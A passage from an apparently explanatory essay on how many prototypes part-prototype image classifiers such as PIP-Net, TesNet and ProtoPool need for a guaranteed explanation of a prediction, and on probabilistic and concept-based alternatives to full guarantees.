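With the better method for each dataset, PIP-Net has the shortest lists on Flowers and CUB. Soria and colleagues write that it has the shortest lists on all three datasets, but TesNet's 4.4% on Pets is about 16 of 370 prototypes, fewer than PIP-Net's 30. They conclude that sparse, non-negative weights make guarantees easier. The results on CUB and Flowers support this, although 18 prototypes is more than the four that PIP-Net typically uses for the predicted class.

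The total number of prototypes matters less. ProtoPool has about a ninth as many as ProtoPNet on CUB and needs about a fifth as many to guarantee a prediction. But TesNet, with 2,000 prototypes, needs slightly fewer than ProtoPool. TesNet keeps the subspaces of different classes apart, while ProtoPool's classes share prototypes, and a shared prototype raises a rival class's score as well as the predicted class's. That could explain why ProtoPool needs almost a third of its pool for a guarantee.

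Soria and colleagues prefer to compare architectures by relative size, because they had not pruned any of the models and pruning would shorten the lists. However, a model scores better on relative size if it has prototypes it doesn't need. TesNet scores ten times better than ProtoPool on CUB, but a user would have to read 58 prototypes for one model and 67 for the other.

The number of prototypes needed also varies widely between photographs. PIP-Net's average of 18 on CUB has a standard deviation of 38, and TesNet's average of 58 has a standard deviation of 156. Since a list can't have fewer than one entry, most photographs probably need fewer than the average and a few need very many. The number also varies between training runs. The three ProtoPNets for CUB needed 239, 314 and 427 prototypes, so small differences between architectures may not mean much.

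### Whether a full guarantee asks too much

Soria and colleagues agree that people can't interpret an explanation with hundreds of prototypes, but they argue that making an explanation sufficient should take priority over making it short. If a model has no short sufficient explanations, they say, the problem may be the model.

Others who work on formal explanations are more willing to give up certainty. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), a review of the field, acknowledges that guaranteed explanations can be much larger than a person can understand, and suggests probabilistic explanations as a remedy. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, give the example of an approved loan. Guaranteeing the approval might require fixing six facts about the applicant, including citizenship and years in employment. Fixing only income and debt ratio might still lead to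 approval for 98% of the applicants who share them.

Most users would probably prefer the two facts. But the 2% depends on the choice of applicants, and for birds it would depend on the choice of photographs. A rate measured on ordinary photographs may not hold for unusual ones, where a guarantee would be most useful. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) also develop probabilistic explanations because of the size problem, but warn that a lack of rigour can have disastrous consequences when decisions affect people.

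*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* weakens the guarantee differently, by considering only the image being explained. A set of concepts is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when any combination of the other concepts is erased from the network's representation of that image. The resulting explanations are short, and a few of them cover most images of a class.

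To avoid testing every combination, the paper assumes that restoring an erased concept never turns the model away from its original prediction. Its experiments support this assumption for the models tested, but it fails for part-prototype classifiers. If the only remaining prototype belongs to the predicted species and has an activation of 3, that species scores 3 and its rivals score 0. Restoring a rival's prototype with an activation of 4 changes the prediction to that rival. A fair test would therefore erase the predicted species' unlisted prototypes but leave the rivals' activations as they are.

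In the example with ten prototypes per class, suppose the closest rival actually scores 20. Five listed prototypes then pass this test with 23 points, while four fail with 18.8. The full guarantee needed nine because it also had to cover images in which the rival scores much higher. The five are a reasonable answer for a user who wants to know why this bird got its label, but someone who wants to use the explanation as a rule for other photographs needs the nine.

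ProtoPool fails even a weaker standard. Davoodi and colleagues found that its ten most active prototypes rarely lead to the same decision as its whole pool on CUB, so its short explanations are incomplete even for the photograph they describe.
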